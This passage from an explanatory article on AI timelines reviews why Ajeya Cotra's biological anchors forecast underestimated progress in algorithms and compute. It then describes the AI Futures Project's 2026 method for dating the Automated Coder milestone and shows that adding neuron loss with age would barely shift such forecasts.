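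He mainly blames Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but data from Epoch AI suggest that their efficiency tripled each year. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't work directly on a goal that nobody has reached. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

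She also underestimated the growth in physical computing power, though this error was smaller. It arose partly because developers ran their training for longer, which her model left out. The review draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which combines these inputs into "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms.

| | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
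| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Growth in effective compute per year | about 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

The last row assumes constant growth. Cotra expected growth to slow, so her actual dates were more than 22 years after 2020. When Crox put the newer data into a 2023 extension of her model by Tom Davidson, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander says this matches current opinion, but that agreement does not show that the corrected model is right.

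He does not blame the estimate of brain capacity, 10^15 FLOP/s, but that doesn't mean the past six years have confirmed it, because the model isn't very sensitive to it. If the true figure were ten times higher, a brain-sized network would do ten times as much computation per second and have ten times as many parameters. If training data grow in proportion to parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, the training requirement would rise a hundredfold. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that would delay the forecast by less than two years, whereas an error in the growth rate can shift it by a decade.

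By the review's figures, AI has already passed the median for the lifetime anchor. Threefold improvement a year makes algorithms about 730 times as efficient after six years, so GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would be worth about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, some 70 times that median. Yet AI has not so far changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Either the lifetime anchor was too low, or the effects take years to appear after training. The lowest neural network anchor, 10^31 FLOP, is only about 14 times Astra's adjusted figure. If growth continued at 10.7 times a year, developers would reach that anchor in late 2027 and the highest, 10^38, in 2034, although money and hardware may well slow them down before then.

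It is too early to reject the lowest neural network anchor, since nobody has yet trained a model with the equivalent of 10^31 FLOP. Alexander thinks it is ruled out because models can do tasks that take people seconds and this has not been enough. But his argument is about the length of the tasks a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example. Karnofsky points out that a model trained only to write the next sentence could write a whole essay one sentence at a time. Models can now do tasks that take a skilled person a day, so short training examples may go further than many people expected.

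The review also credits some of the critics. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed that a complicated model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, though he was more worried about hardware prices than algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra was overconfident because she used single values for trends that should have had ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones Alexander now considers typical. Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner than the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better. So far deep learning has succeeded quickly, and the new approach he thought likely has not appeared.

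### What forecasters use in 2026

Forecasters can now measure what AI models do, so they no longer need the brain to guess how far AI has to go. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In its mid-2026 update, the group estimates the date from how much AI speeds up programmers, how fast AI companies' revenue is growing, and how long a task AI can complete, without using brain capacity.

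The group gives most weight to the speed-up. A simple version of its model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around spring 2028.

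This result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. The table varies only that estimate and keeps Kokotajlo's other two.

| Present speed-up | Source | Months to a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

METR thinks its study understated AI's effect, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may overstate it.

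Task lengths are easier to measure but harder to interpret, since nobody knows what length would correspond to replacing a company's programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. These forecasts also change quickly. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

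These models keep much of Cotra's framework. They still track effective compute and estimate how much of it a given ability requires, but they base the estimate on the performance of existing AI. The brain remains useful as a rough check on whether a machine has remotely enough computing power for a task, and some economic models still take their training requirement from brain-based estimates. Brain estimates mattered more in 2020, when the best models could do so little that their performance was a poor guide to what human-level AI would need.

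### Adding an ageing term

None of these forecasts includes the loss of neurons with age, and adding it would hardly change them. The lifetime anchor covers only the first 32 years of life. At the Danish rate of loss, a person has about 2% fewer neocortical neurons at 32 than at 18, and the average shortfall over the 32 years is about 0.4%. Lowering the estimate of the brain's computation by 0.4% would bring the predicted date forward by roughly a day.

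Even if the brain had 10% fewer neurons throughout those years, the lifetime requirement would fall by only 10%. That would bring the date forward by 30 days at the growth rate Cotra expected, or 16 days at the rate in Epoch AI's data. The shift would be about twice as large for the neural network anchors, because a smaller brain also implies fewer parameters to train.

Models based on task lengths don't use brain capacity, but they depend on how fast people work, because METR measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. If those people worked 10% more slowly, every task would count as 10% longer. With the length of task that AI can complete doubling every 3.6 months, that would move a forecast by about two weeks.
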